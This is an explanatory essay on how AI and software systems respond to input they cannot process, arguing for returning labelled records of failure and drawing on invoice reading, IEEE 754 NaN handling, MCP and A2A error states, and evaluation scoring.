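# Returning a documented outcome instead of halting: how AI systems deal with input they cannot handle

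## What happens when an AI system meets input it was not built for

Unhandled input is input for which a system has no working rule, procedure or learned competence. An online form with a fixed list of countries gets almost none, because a programmer can write a rule for every entry, but a system that takes in photographs, scanned letters or ordinary sentences gets it routinely, so someone has to decide how the system responds. It can stop, continue with a made-up value, switch to a second method that is usually weaker, decline to answer, or return a record of what it tried and what happened. The choice matters because most such systems pass their output to other systems, which act on whatever they receive.

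The world produces an estimated 550 billion invoices a year, according to *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026), and companies want the figures in their accounts without anyone typing them in. A service might read the totals from 10,000 invoices and pass them to a payment program. If it can handle 95% of the documents, it will fail on the other 500 for many different reasons, such as handwriting, a fold across the amount in a photograph, a letter that lists three invoices and three totals, or a script the service was not built to read.

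### Why nobody can list the odd cases in advance

Input is open-ended when it has no fixed list of possible values. Invoice layouts are open-ended, but designers of invoice software once wrote templates describing where each figure sits on a known form. These worked well until a layout changed. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text, interpret a document by meaning rather than position, so they can handle many layouts that nobody has described to them. This leaves fewer unreadable invoices, but listing them is no easier.

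This difficulty predates language models and arises even when designers severely restrict the input. McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, discussed MYCIN, a rule-based program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and accepted only single words and standard phrases. MYCIN was finished before medicine understood the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease, and a doctor who typed in a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". A doctor who entered cholera bacteria in the intestines got only a recommendation of two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. MYCIN detected that it had no rule for the new bacterium, but its rules produced an answer for cholera, so it did not detect that the answer was inadequate. McCarthy called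 such programs brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually unable to recognise their own limits.

More training data helps, but in the most varied settings nobody has yet found where the gains end. In *From Word to World* (2025), researchers trained language models on between 1,000 and 160,000 recorded sequences to predict how an environment responds to an action. For a simulated web shop, accuracy stopped improving at roughly 70,000 sequences. For StableToolBench, a set of tasks that call many different web services, it was still rising at 160,000. The researchers attributed this to rare phrasings and the many ways in which service calls combine. The study tested prediction rather than document reading, and accuracy on StableToolBench may level off just past 160,000.

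When a template finds no figure in the expected box, it usually returns nothing, but a model that reads images can produce a figure anyway. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, explains that such models combine the marks on the page with expectations about what usually appears in that kind of text, and rely mostly on the expectations when the page is badly damaged. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model of that year, reporting values that a degraded image does not contain. The paper partly attributes this to training, where developers generally assume clean input. The problem persists in later models. *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists plausible but wrong values as its main limitation, especially on blurred or partly covered pages. It also describes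 a fault in which the model repeats one word until it reaches its output limit.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers use the terms fault, error and failure to describe how a bad page leads to a bad payment. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

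Suppose the true total in the folded photograph is 1,800 euros. The fold is an external fault, and it does harm only because the reader has an internal weakness, which is that it never learned to handle folds. The error is the number 1,300 in the reader's memory. Nothing has failed yet, and a check might still catch the number. The failure occurs when the reader delivers 1,300 to the payment program. The wrong number is an external fault for that program, and the sequence starts again there.

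The taxonomy separates signalled failures, which the system detects and announces, from unsignalled ones. Detectors raise false alarms and also miss real losses. This limits every policy for unhandled input, because a service can report only the failures it detects. If the reader returns 1,300 with full confidence, the policy is never applied. MYCIN's cholera advice was also an undetected failure.

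Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, which a written specification can get wrong. A service that returns 0 whenever it cannot process an invoice follows the instruction "return a number for every invoice", but it still fails. They define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, and a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A robust invoice reader may therefore leave 500 invoices unread if this does no more harm than the company can accept.

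### Partial and total functions

In mathematics, a function is total if it gives a result for every input in its domain, and partial if it is undefined for some. Division is partial because dividing by zero has no result. In *Parse, don't validate*, Alexis King (2019) gives the example of a function that returns the first item of a list, which is partial because an empty list has no first item. King adds that any program that turns loosely structured input into more structured output is inherently partial and needs some notion of failure. An invoice reader, for example, maps documents to amounts of money, and for some documents it has no amount to return.

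King describes two ways of making a partial function total. A programmer can promise less, so that the function returns either the first item of a list or an explicit "nothing", and every program that calls it has to handle both. Or the programmer can accept less, so that the function takes only lists known to be non-empty. King prefers to accept less, because one check at the start then replaces many later ones. Checking that a list is non-empty takes almost no work, but checking that an invoice page is readable would take most of the work of reading it, so some part of the service still has to promise less.

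Programmers can also take the dangerous option of assigning an arbitrary result to the undefined cases, as some languages do when they define division by zero to give zero. A service that returns 0 for every unreadable invoice is a total function in the mathematical sense, because it never stops and gives every document a result. Always returning something is therefore not enough to make a system robust. The result for an unreadable invoice must also be distinguishable from a real invoice amount.

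### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

In many newer systems, a language model's output determines the next step. An agent is a language model that works in steps by calling tools such as databases, web services and shells (programs that run typed commands). The harness is the ordinary code around the model that runs the tools and returns their results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines the user's request and other instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model generates either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command and report its output. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

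Suppose an invoice agent calls a text-recognition program on document 20 and the program crashes. The harness may pass on the full error, a bare "failed", or an empty string that looks like a blank page, and the model has only that text to go on. The run ends when the model sends its closing message, whether that message is "all totals extracted" or "500 documents unread". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, written for people who test agents, similarly distinguishes an agent's report from the outcome. An agent may finish by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

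Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, and calls systems that follow predefined code paths "workflows". The two differ greatly in how they deal with input they cannot handle, such as an unreadable invoice. A programmer chooses a workflow's response in advance, while an agent can arrive at any response during a run, and at different responses for different invoices.

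### One unreadable invoice, five responses

Suppose first that the service halts at the first invoice it cannot read. If the unreadable invoices are scattered at random, the chance that the first one is document n is 0.95^(n−1) × 0.05, so the service halts on average at document 20 (1/0.05). About half of all runs end by the 14th document, and the chance of getting through all 10,000 is about 10^−223. An average run delivers 19 totals and leaves 9,980 documents unopened, about 9,480 of which the service could have read.

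In this example, document 20 is the folded photograph. The bill is for 1,500 euros plus 300 euros of tax, but the fold hides the line with the total of 1,800 euros. The service has detected that it cannot read that line.

If the AI system halts after sending 19 invoice totals, the payment program receives nothing more. Unless the program checks for an end-of-batch marker, it treats those 19 as the whole day's invoices.

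If it returns 0, the payment program treats the invoice as one with nothing owed and closes it. Nobody can find the mistake later by searching for zeros, because some invoices really do come to zero. Such values can appear even when the programmer is careful. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a feature that makes a model's answer follow a fixed format, guarantees that the model never omits a required field. If the format requires a numerical total and offers no alternative, the model will therefore return a number even when the page doesn't contain one. In a developers' forum thread, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, one participant got filler such as the year 1970 from a request that contained no message. A reply suggested allowing a second type of answer, "insufficient_info", which is another form of King's weaker promise.

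The service can also try a cruder reader, such as a program that picks the largest number on the page. With the total hidden, it returns 1,500, and the payment program treats that as the full amount and underpays the supplier by 300 euros. Such mix-ups are common enough that the instructions to the model in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of automatic document reading, explain the difference between net, gross and amount due. The reason for having a cruder reader is that it might well be right on a different odd document.

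If the service abstains, it returns an explicit "no total", and the payment program treats the invoice as open with the amount unknown. A clerk who picks it up has to work out the total from scratch.

If the system returns a record of the attempt, including the reason it failed, the payment program treats the invoice as open and can use that reason to choose the next step, such as asking the supplier for a flat scan. The record may well contain an abstention, but it also describes what happened. The invoice remains unread, but all 10,000 documents now have an entry, though only about 9,500 have a total.

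Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, described an outage in which one version of its software halted on bad input and another returned a default value. A configuration file for its bot detector had doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 entries. The newer version of the traffic software crashed on the file and returned error pages. The older version showed no error but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real people. Customers who did not use the score noticed nothing. During the outage, Cloudflare's engineers moved two services back to the older version because it did less damage. The error pages also did not reveal the cause. Good and bad files alternated every few minutes, so the network recovered and failed again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

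### Losing function openly and hiding the loss

Graceful degradation means carrying on with less function and making the reduction clear to whoever relies on the system. Avižienis and colleagues describe a close equivalent, in which a system that has partially failed signals to its users that it is in a degraded mode, such as slow, limited or emergency service. A system hides a failure when it carries on with less function but its output looks the same as before. The same code can do either, depending on whether it labels its output. If the cruder reader's 1,500 arrives with the label "backup reader, total line illegible", the payment program can hold it for a clerk, but without the label the program pays it.

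Some concealment is deliberate and useful. Engineers build systems with spare components so that one can break without users noticing, a practice known as masking. According to the taxonomy, masking alone can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of the spares, so practical designs generally detect the breakage as well. This loss could go unnoticed in an invoice service if its main reader stopped working and the cruder one supplied every total. Many of the payments might still be correct, and the operators would have no sign that they were depending on the backup.

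A label also needs something downstream to act on it. If the payment program reads the amount but not the label beside it, it pays the labelled 1,500 just as it would an unlabelled one. Avižienis and colleagues measure one system's trust in another by how far the first lacks means of tolerating the second's failures. By that measure, the payment program trusts the reader completely, whether or not its programmers intended that.

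## What a documented outcome is and what it must contain

A documented outcome is a returned record of what a system attempted and what resulted, in a form that can't be mistaken for the requested output if there is none. A function that always returns a documented outcome has the return type "result or described failure". For an input x, it always returns either ok(y), where y is the requested output, or failed(r), where r describes the attempt. King's weaker promise, to return an explicit "nothing" for the first item of an empty list, has the same structure but lacks the description.

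The labels "ok" and "failed" are necessary because often every value of the output type is a possible result, so none can be reserved for failure. Even −1 could be the total of a credit note. With labels, n possible totals and m possible failure records make n + m different return values, and a program can tell totals from failures by the label alone.

### Six fields and four conditions

A useful record has six fields. For document 20, the folded photograph, they might look like this:

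| Field | Entry for document 20 |
|---|---|
| Input | Document 20, one photograph |
| What the system attempted | Two passes with the main reader, the second at higher contrast |
| What resulted | Net amount (1,500 euros) and tax (300 euros) read, total not read |
| What changed in the world | Nothing |
| Cause, if known | A fold covers the total line |
| Whether a retry is safe | Yes, but the same photograph will probably give the same result |

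A retry is safe if it does no further harm, which is true of rereading an image but not of paying a bill again. The field that records changes in the world matters most for agents, because their tools can act before a run fails. If an agent emails the supplier and then crashes, a second run will send another email.

The record also has to meet four conditions. It must be distinguishable from success, which rules out a 0 in the amount column. It must be true, because if it lists a total as omitted by the supplier when a fold covers it, a clerk will chase a mistake nobody made. If the cause can't be determined, the service should leave that field empty. The record must be specific enough to act on, such as "total line covered by a fold" rather than "error". Finally, the receiver must be able to read it. A precise entry in the reader's own log doesn't help a payment program that receives only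 amounts.

### Arithmetic that carries on after 0/0

Computer arithmetic has had a fairly complete design of this kind since 1985. IEEE 754 is the standard that nearly all numerical software follows for floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. It specifies what a processor does when a calculation such as 0/0 has no answer.

Before the standard, programs usually halted when they met input they could not handle. *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) describes a different response on IBM's System/370 computers. Every bit pattern on those machines represented a valid number, so a square-root routine had to return a number for any input. Given −4, the Fortran routine printed an error message that a person might read, but it returned only the number 2 to the program.

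IEEE 754 reserves some bit patterns for results that are not ordinary numbers, one in every 256 in the 32-bit format. Two of the reserved patterns stand for plus and minus infinity, and the other 16,777,214 all mean NaN, "not a number". When a program computes 0/0, the processor delivers NaN as the result, raises a flag for "invalid operation" and goes on to the next instruction. The flag is typically a single bit that stays raised until the program lowers it. In *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754*, Kahan (1997), one of the standard's main designers, lists seven operations that have this effect, including the square root of a negative number and infinity minus infinity. He explains that the processor delivers NaN only because any other value would most likely cause worse confusion.

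Goldberg illustrates the benefit of continuing instead of halting with the example of a program that searches for a point where a function f equals zero. The program may try values of x where f is undefined. Halting there would end the search, even though the program only needed to try another value. With NaN, the program can discard the guess and continue. Kahan notes that Hewlett-Packard calculators had a root-finder that did this, stepping back towards an earlier guess. Older machines also had special values, such as the "Indefinites" of the CDC 6600 in 1963, but according to Kahan nobody used them because doing so interrupted the program. NaN lets a program postpone a decision until more evidence is available, which Kahan considers usually but not always better.

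By the four conditions, NaN is distinguishable from every number and true, but hardly specific, and it contains neither the input nor the cause. The standard gives each NaN spare bits in which software could record how or where it arose, but Kahan reported in 1997 that no software used them. Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues (2022) still found this use so rare that their design in *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK* treats all NaNs as equal.

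### How a NaN spreads and how it gets lost

Arithmetic on a NaN nearly always gives another NaN. If d is negative, the square root of d is NaN, and so is the expression (−b + √d)/2a. One NaN among 10,000 invoice amounts turns their sum into NaN. This prevents a plausible but wrong total, but doesn't show which invoice caused the problem.

Some operations rightly remove a NaN. Under Kahan's rule, a function that gives the same result for every possible value of an argument should also give that result when the argument is NaN. For example, the length √(x² + y²) is infinite whenever x is infinite, so it stays infinite when y is NaN. Kahan adds that without any way to get rid of NaNs, a program might as well stop at the first one.

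Comparisons remove NaNs in a more dangerous way, because they return only true or false, and neither result shows that an input was NaN. Under IEEE 754, NaN < 5 and NaN ≥ 5 are both false. Suppose a payment program has the rule "if the amount is over 10,000 euros, hold it for approval, otherwise pay". A NaN amount fails the test and goes to the payment step. The rule "if the amount is at most 10,000 euros, pay, otherwise hold" is equivalent for every real amount, but it would send the NaN to a clerk. The only comparison that is true for a NaN is "not equal", so a program can detect one by testing whether a value differs from itself. Kahan complained that some compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, "optimised" this test away.

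Maximum functions can lose a NaN because they rely on comparisons. Demmel and colleagues examined the BLAS, a widely used library of basic vector and matrix operations. Its ISAMAX routine finds the position of the entry with the largest absolute value. It starts with the first entry and switches to a later one whenever that one is larger. For the list [0, NaN, 2] it skips the NaN, because "NaN > 0" is false, and returns position 3. For [NaN, 0, 2] it starts with the NaN, finds nothing larger and returns position 1. Experts disagree about the right answer. Kahan saw good reasons to define the maximum of NaN and 5 as 5, which suits people who use NaN for missing data. The 2019 revision of the standard added maximum and minimum operations that return NaN if either input is NaN, but Demmel and colleagues expected them to take a while to reach compilers.

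Several small losses can combine into a clean-looking wrong answer. LAPACK, a library built on the BLAS, solves systems of equations, and Demmel and colleagues give it this one:

1·x₁ + 0·x₂ = 0
NaN·x₁ + 2·x₂ = 1

The usual method subtracts NaN times the first equation from the second. The coefficient 2 should then become 2 − NaN·0, which is NaN. The older version of the routine detects the factor 0, skips the multiplication to save time and keeps the 2. It does the same on the right-hand side, where 1 − NaN·0 stays 1. It then divides 1 by 2 and returns x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, with no sign that the input contained a NaN. This answer would be correct if the NaN stood for an unknown finite number, because x₁ is 0. But a NaN may also stand for something infinite, and zero times infinity is undefined.

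The flags were meant to record problems that the returned values don't show, and sometimes they are the only record. Goldberg's example is x/(x² + 1). If x is so large that x² overflows, the denominator becomes infinite and the result is 0 instead of a number close to 1/x. The 0 looks ordinary, but the overflow flag is set. In the LAPACK example, no flag is set either, because the processor raises "invalid operation" when it creates a NaN, and this NaN was already in the input.

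A flag is also useless if no program reads it. Kahan found that Microsoft's C compilers reserved the invalid-operation flag for their own purposes, so programmers could not use it. Other compilers moved calculations past the instructions that checked the flags. Kahan described a vicious circle in which few programmers used these features because languages didn't support them, and compiler writers concluded that nobody wanted them. Hauser (1996) argued that programming languages should provide standard access to the flags. Later versions of Fortran and C defined such access but let each implementation choose whether to provide it, and graphics processors may not offer it. Demmel and colleagues therefore decided not to rely on flags.

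In one proposal for a fuller report, each routine can return an array with one entry for every matrix or vector it handled. The entry is −1 if the routine did not check it, 0 if it checked and found no problem, and 1, 2 or 3 if it found an infinity or NaN in the input, the output or both. Kahan proposed a log, which he called "Retrospective Diagnostics", that groups suspicious events by their place in the program. An event that recurs a million times at one place then takes up one entry, so unusual entries stand out. These proposals have been slow to become routine practice. *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (2026) includes consistent handling of infinities and NaNs among its proposed requirements, but leaves the tests for future work.

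### Outcome fields in agent protocols and model APIs

AI agents now have their own standard outcome fields. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification *Tools* (2026) defines how programs called servers offer tools to language models, and it provides two ways to report failure. A protocol error means the request itself was wrong, for instance because it named a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error arrives inside an ordinary result, with the field `isError` set to true and a text message for the model. The specification's example message includes the current date and the rule that a departure date must be in the future, which is enough information for a model to correct its request.

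Whether a model can see an error depends on how it is reported. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, explains that the model reads tool errors but never sees protocol errors. The specification is less strict and allows the client, the software on the model's side, to pass protocol errors on to the model. The Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors* reclassified invalid-argument errors as tool errors so that a model could read them and try again without human help.

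A program that checks the wrong field can still mistake a failure for a success. Every MCP result now has a resultType, and a failed tool call has the type "complete" because the type shows only that the answer is final and the server needs no more input. Model Context Protocol (2026), the list of changes in the July 2026 revision, also requires clients to assume "complete" when an older server omits the field.

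The meaning of "failed" for long-running tasks has changed between versions of the protocol. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), the November 2025 revision, a task whose tool call returned isError true counted as "failed". Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the newer extension, the same task counts as "completed", and "failed" is only for protocol errors. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, calls this a clearer separation of the two kinds of error. Either rule works for a client that knows which one applies. But a company that counts "failed" tasks would see its failure rate drop after upgrading, even if its tools failed as often as before.

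Agents use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to delegate work to other agents. The delegating agent cannot see the other's tools, model or plan, so it depends heavily on the reported state of the task. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists nine states. Four are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. Two mean the task is waiting, either for more input or for the client to prove its identity, and two mean it is submitted or under way. The ninth, "unspecified", exists because the data format needs a zero value. An agent can use "rejected" to report that it declined a task and "failed" to report that it tried without success.

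This distinction can disappear when a message passes from one interface to another. The *task lifecycle* documentation from Corti, a health-care AI company, describes two interfaces for A2A tasks. One of them reports both "rejected" and "identity check required" as "failed", with an explanatory message. If a client reads the state but ignores the message, a task that needed only a login to continue looks finished.

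Language model APIs also have outcome fields. Anthropic's returns a stop reason with each response, which shows whether the model finished its turn, reached its output limit, requested a tool or refused. OpenAI's Structured Outputs puts a refusal in a separate field because it would not fit the requested format. These fields describe how the model stopped writing. If a model invents a total for the folded invoice and finishes normally, the stop reason is the same as for a correct total.

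None of these fields covers the whole record. An MCP error result, for example, has no separate field for what the tool changed before it failed or whether a retry is safe. A model can act on that information only if the tool's programmer included it in the text.

### When the format has no place for failure

A strict output format can give a modern system the same problem as the System/370 square root. MCP lets a tool declare a schema, a formal description of the fields in its output. Servers must then return structured results that match the schema, with no stated exception for failed calls. The specification's weather tool must return a temperature, a description of conditions and a humidity. If the humidity sensor breaks, a server that follows the rule literally must still send a humidity.

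For language models, the pressure comes from how software enforces a format. A model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next token. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, then divides the probability of each permitted token by S, the sum of the permitted tokens' original probabilities. Suppose that at the folded total a model gives 90% to the word "illegible", 6% to the digit 1 and 4% to the other digits. If the field accepts only a number, S is 10%, and the digit 1 rises from 6% to 60%. The receiving program gets only the number, with no record that the model gave "illegible" 90%.

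The remedy is to permit a second answer, like the "insufficient_info" from the developers' forum, preferably with a reason attached. Allowing an empty value in place of the number is simpler, and an empty value can't be confused with a real total, but it leaves out the reason. Both changes make an honest answer possible, but neither ensures that the model chooses the failure option when it should.

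### What "always" can mean

A function can't return a record if it never finishes, and programmers cannot always find out beforehand whether it will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program and input, a result now known as the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes a program p and runs the checker to find out whether p finishes when given its own text as input. If the checker outputs "finishes", the contrary program loops forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", the contrary program stops. Given its own text, the contrary program therefore finishes exactly when the checker outputs "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this case, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

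Programmers can still prove that many particular programs finish, but they rarely can for an agent that chooses its own commands. Even simple code can surprise them, as in Goldberg's example of a loop that repeats until x is at least 100. If an error sets x to NaN and the program carries on, the comparison is false every time, so the program loops forever instead of crashing.

A budget solves this problem by changing what the function is guaranteed to return. The harness allows a set number of steps, seconds or euros and then returns "did not finish within the limit". That statement is true whether the run would have ended a second later or never. A limit loses some results and still wastes some time. With a limit of 60 seconds per invoice, the service stops before finishing a page that needs 61. If all 500 unreadable invoices ran to the limit one after another, they would take 8 hours and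 20 minutes.

Something outside the process has to enforce the time limit, because a process that has crashed or is waiting for a reply cannot run the code that would report the problem. Engineers therefore use a watchdog, a separate program or device with its own clock that acts when the main process misses a deadline. When several components set their own time limits, those limits can conflict. In A2A, a request to another agent by default waits until the task ends or needs something from the client. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, because a gateway between the two agents may cut the connection before the job finishes. The client's request then times out, while the other agent may still be working.

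A power cut can also stop the process before it writes anything. The system should therefore store the input and planned action before each attempt, then add the result afterwards. After a restart, an entry with no result means the attempt may have begun, but its outcome is unknown. As a related safeguard, the MCP tasks extension bars a server from sending the client a task's identifier until it has stored the task durably enough for a later lookup to find it. The specification also advises clients to save the identifier so that they can resume checking the task after a crash.

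Even then, the disk that holds the records can fail, and so can the watchdog. Only while both work can the system guarantee that every accepted input has an entry by its deadline, whether that entry is a result, a described failure or "outcome unknown". The receiver needs its own deadline in case either fails.

### An empty search, a partial result and an unanswered payment

Before paying an invoice, an agent might search for earlier payments with the same invoice number. If the search works and finds none, the empty list is the requested output, and the agent can pay. If the database is down, the search can't show whether the invoice was paid. Programmers sometimes write tools that catch such an error and return an empty list, and the agent then pays an invoice that the company may already have paid. A schema check won't detect the mistake, because an empty list is a valid list. Demmel and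 colleagues avoid the same confusion by using separate codes for "not checked" and "checked and fine".

The record of a successful search must also describe what the search covered. "No earlier payment" means little if the tool searched only this year's records and the first payment was last December. The field for what the system attempted therefore belongs in records of successes as well as failures.

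When a system returns partial results, one bad item can spoil others. *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* describes this problem in the multiplication of two matrices, or tables of numbers. In the conventional method, each row of the result depends on only one row of the first matrix, so a NaN in that row spoils only one row of the result. Faster methods like Volker Strassen's combine several rows to save work, so the NaN spreads further. An invoice service has a similar choice. If it reads each invoice in a separate model call, a page that makes the model repeat itself endlessly spoils the result for only one invoice. If it puts 20 invoices into one call, the same page can use up the output limit, and the service can lose the results for the other invoices too.

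The label must also show which parts of the result failed. MCP's isError is a single yes or no for the whole result. If a tool reads 19 of 20 invoices, setting isError to yes casts doubt on the 19 successes, and setting it to no hides the failure, unless the tool lists each invoice separately. LAPACK's single status number had the same limitation, so Demmel and colleagues propose an array. Similarly, the label on a total must state what the total covers. The total of 9,500 invoices is correct if labeled "9,500 of 10,000 invoices" but wrong if labeled "today's invoices".

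The result for a single invoice can also be partial. On document 20, the service can add the net amount and the tax to get 1,800 euros, which is the correct total, but the service calculated it instead of reading it from the invoice. On another invoice, the same calculation could overstate the amount due because a deposit had already been paid. The record should therefore mark the 1,800 euros as calculated, so that the payment program can accept or reject calculated amounts.

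In the payment case, even a system that reports truthfully lacks the information it needs. Suppose the payment program orders the bank to transfer 1,800 euros and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The order may never have reached the bank, the bank may have paid and the network lost its reply, or the bank may still be processing the order. The program cannot distinguish these cases, so it has no grounds for recording either "paid" or "failed". It should record that it ordered the transfer, received no reply within 30 seconds and could not determine whether the money moved. Retrying is unsafe until someone has checked with the bank.

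The agent protocols have no good place for this record. None of A2A's four final states means "outcome unknown". Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the "unspecified" state as unknown or indeterminate, but does not list it as final. MCP's 2025 revision could produce a false record. Once a client had cancelled a task, the status had to remain "cancelled" even if the work ran to completion, so a completed payment could stay recorded as cancelled. In the newer extension, cancelling is only a request, and a task that finishes anyway can end as "completed". However, the client may delete its own data on the task as soon as it sends the request, and might then never learn that the payment went through.

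A retry is safe if the bank can recognise a repeated order. The payment program generates a unique number for the payment, stores it before the first attempt and sends the same number every time, so it still has the number if the connection fails. If the bank has already carried out that order, it returns the earlier result and does not pay again. This works only as long as the bank keeps a record of the number. In the MCP tasks extension, by contrast, the server generates the task's identifier, so if the network loses the first reply, the client has no identifier to look up the task with. The 2025 revision offered a list of tasks that a client could search, but, as Vaswani notes, the 2026 version removed it.

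## Coverage, robustness and the case for recording every attempt

To record every attempt, programmers have to write code for each step that can fail, and someone has to store and read the records. The argument that this effort makes a system more robust has four premises: nobody can list open-ended input in advance, rare kinds of input are nearly certain to turn up at scale, unrecorded failures distort what people know about the system, and records of failures show where to extend it. If all four hold, designers have good reason to make a system return a documented outcome for every input it accepts, provided the code that writes the records works.

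### Listing inputs and listing failures

Experts miss cases even when they write the inputs themselves. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks for agents that work by typing commands. Before release, its makers had people and language models review the tasks, and they also looked for ways to cheat. Within months, its issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited the set and found 28 tasks that needed repair. In 16 of them, the instructions and the grading tests disagreed. One test failed any solution that changed even one byte of a database file, a rule the instructions never mentioned. Twelve tasks had broken because something outside them had changed, such as a software package or a web page, so even a complete list of cases at release would have gone out of date.

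Designers don't need to list inputs, only the ways in which a step can fail, and that list is short. An invoice reader, for example, can crash, run out of time, return nothing or return something that a check rejects. This makes recording easier, because a programmer can write one general rule that stores the input and the error whenever a step fails. But like any policy for odd input, the rule covers only failures that the software detects.

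### Rare kinds of input at scale

Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is of a particular unusual kind, and the service handles 10,000 invoices a day. If these invoices arrive at random, the chance of at least one in a day is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Over a week it is 99.9%. With 100 such kinds, about 63 appear on an average day, and the chance of a day with no unusual invoices is roughly 2 × 10^−44.

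Tests before launch miss most of these kinds. A trial with 1,000 invoices has only a 9.5% chance of including any given kind. A kind that never appears in the trial could still make up 0.3% of all invoices, or 30 documents a day, because a kind that common has a 5% chance of being missed.

The calculation assumes that odd documents arrive independently, but they often don't. A new supplier with a strange layout might send 40 invoices at once and then nothing for weeks. At the same average rate, such a batch arrives about once in 40 days, so the chance of receiving any odd documents on a given day is 2.5% instead of 63%. A batch is still almost certain to arrive within a year, and the service then fails 40 times in one day.

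A more serious objection is that rare inputs may not matter. If an unread invoice takes a clerk five minutes to handle, the company can tolerate one a day. But the company can infer little about how much harm a kind of input does from how often it occurs, since an unusual invoice might be for 2 euros or 2 million. Someone has to know that a kind of input exists and what it did before deciding that it is harmless. This argument gives little reason to record everything in a program that sorts holiday photographs, where even the worst mistake does little harm.

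### Coverage, accounted share and accuracy

Three measures describe how a service handles input. Coverage is the share of inputs for which it gives the requested kind of output. The accounted share is the share of inputs that have a record of what happened, whether or not there was an output. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, and it depends on which inputs are counted in the denominator.

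Suppose the service reads 9,200 of the 10,000 invoices correctly, gets 300 wrong and finds no total on 500. If the company drops the 500, accuracy is 9,200/9,500, or 96.8%. If it counts them, accuracy is 9,200/10,000, or 92.0%. What the service does with those 500 changes the measures as follows, assuming that none of their true totals is zero:

| What the service does with the 500 | Coverage | Accounted share | Accuracy on returned totals | Accuracy on all invoices |
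|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a record of each failure | 95% | 100% | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| Skips them without a record | 95% | 95% | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| Returns 0 for each | 100% | 95% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

Returning 0 gives the best coverage because a 0 has the requested form, so a company that buys software on coverage alone would choose the most dangerous version. The 300 wrong totals count as accounted for in every row because what the reader returned was recorded, so a high accounted share doesn't mean the answers are right.

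In the second row, the company may not know that 92.0% is the correct figure. If 500 invoices leave no trace, the service may have failed to read them, or it may have read them correctly and lost the results, so the share read correctly could be from 92.0% to 97.0%.

If the service counted only incoming documents and failures, the company could calculate the 92.0% but could not find out why the 500 failed. Suppose 300 failed because a server was down for an hour and 200 because the pages were unreadable. Someone measuring how well the reader reads should leave out the 300, which gives 9,200/9,700, or 94.8%. A supplier waiting for payment cares about the 92.0%. Both figures are legitimate, but calculating the 94.8% requires a recorded cause for each failure.

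The 96.8% is also a poor guide to how accurate the service would be if it had to answer every time, because the 500 invoices it left unanswered are mostly the hard ones. If it guessed on those and got one in five right, accuracy over all invoices would be only 93.0%, and the number of wrong payments would rise from 300 to 700.

### How evaluation software counts crashes, timeouts and refusals

People who test AI models face the same choice of denominator. Inspect is evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four test questions. The model answers the first correctly and the second incorrectly, the scoring code crashes on the third, and a second model acting as grader gives an unreadable verdict on the fourth. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, counting only the two scored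 answers. If the crash on the third question had happened while the model was working, and the tester had chosen to score the unfinished work, a verdict of "incorrect" would lower accuracy to 1/3.

When a verdict is unreadable, Inspect stores a NaN with a reason, such as "grader_failed". It leaves the NaN out of the average, which would otherwise become NaN too, and reports how many results it scored and how many it could not. These counts can still miss an unreadable verdict. If a tester runs each question twice, and one question gets a correct answer on one run and an unreadable verdict on the other, the default averaging method reports one scored question, fully correct, and none unscored.

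Refusals and empty answers stay in the denominator and score zero. Inspect labels them separately, but its default averaging converts the label to 0 before calculating accuracy. An agent that declined to answer then gets the same score as one that answered wrongly, and only the individual entries show the difference.

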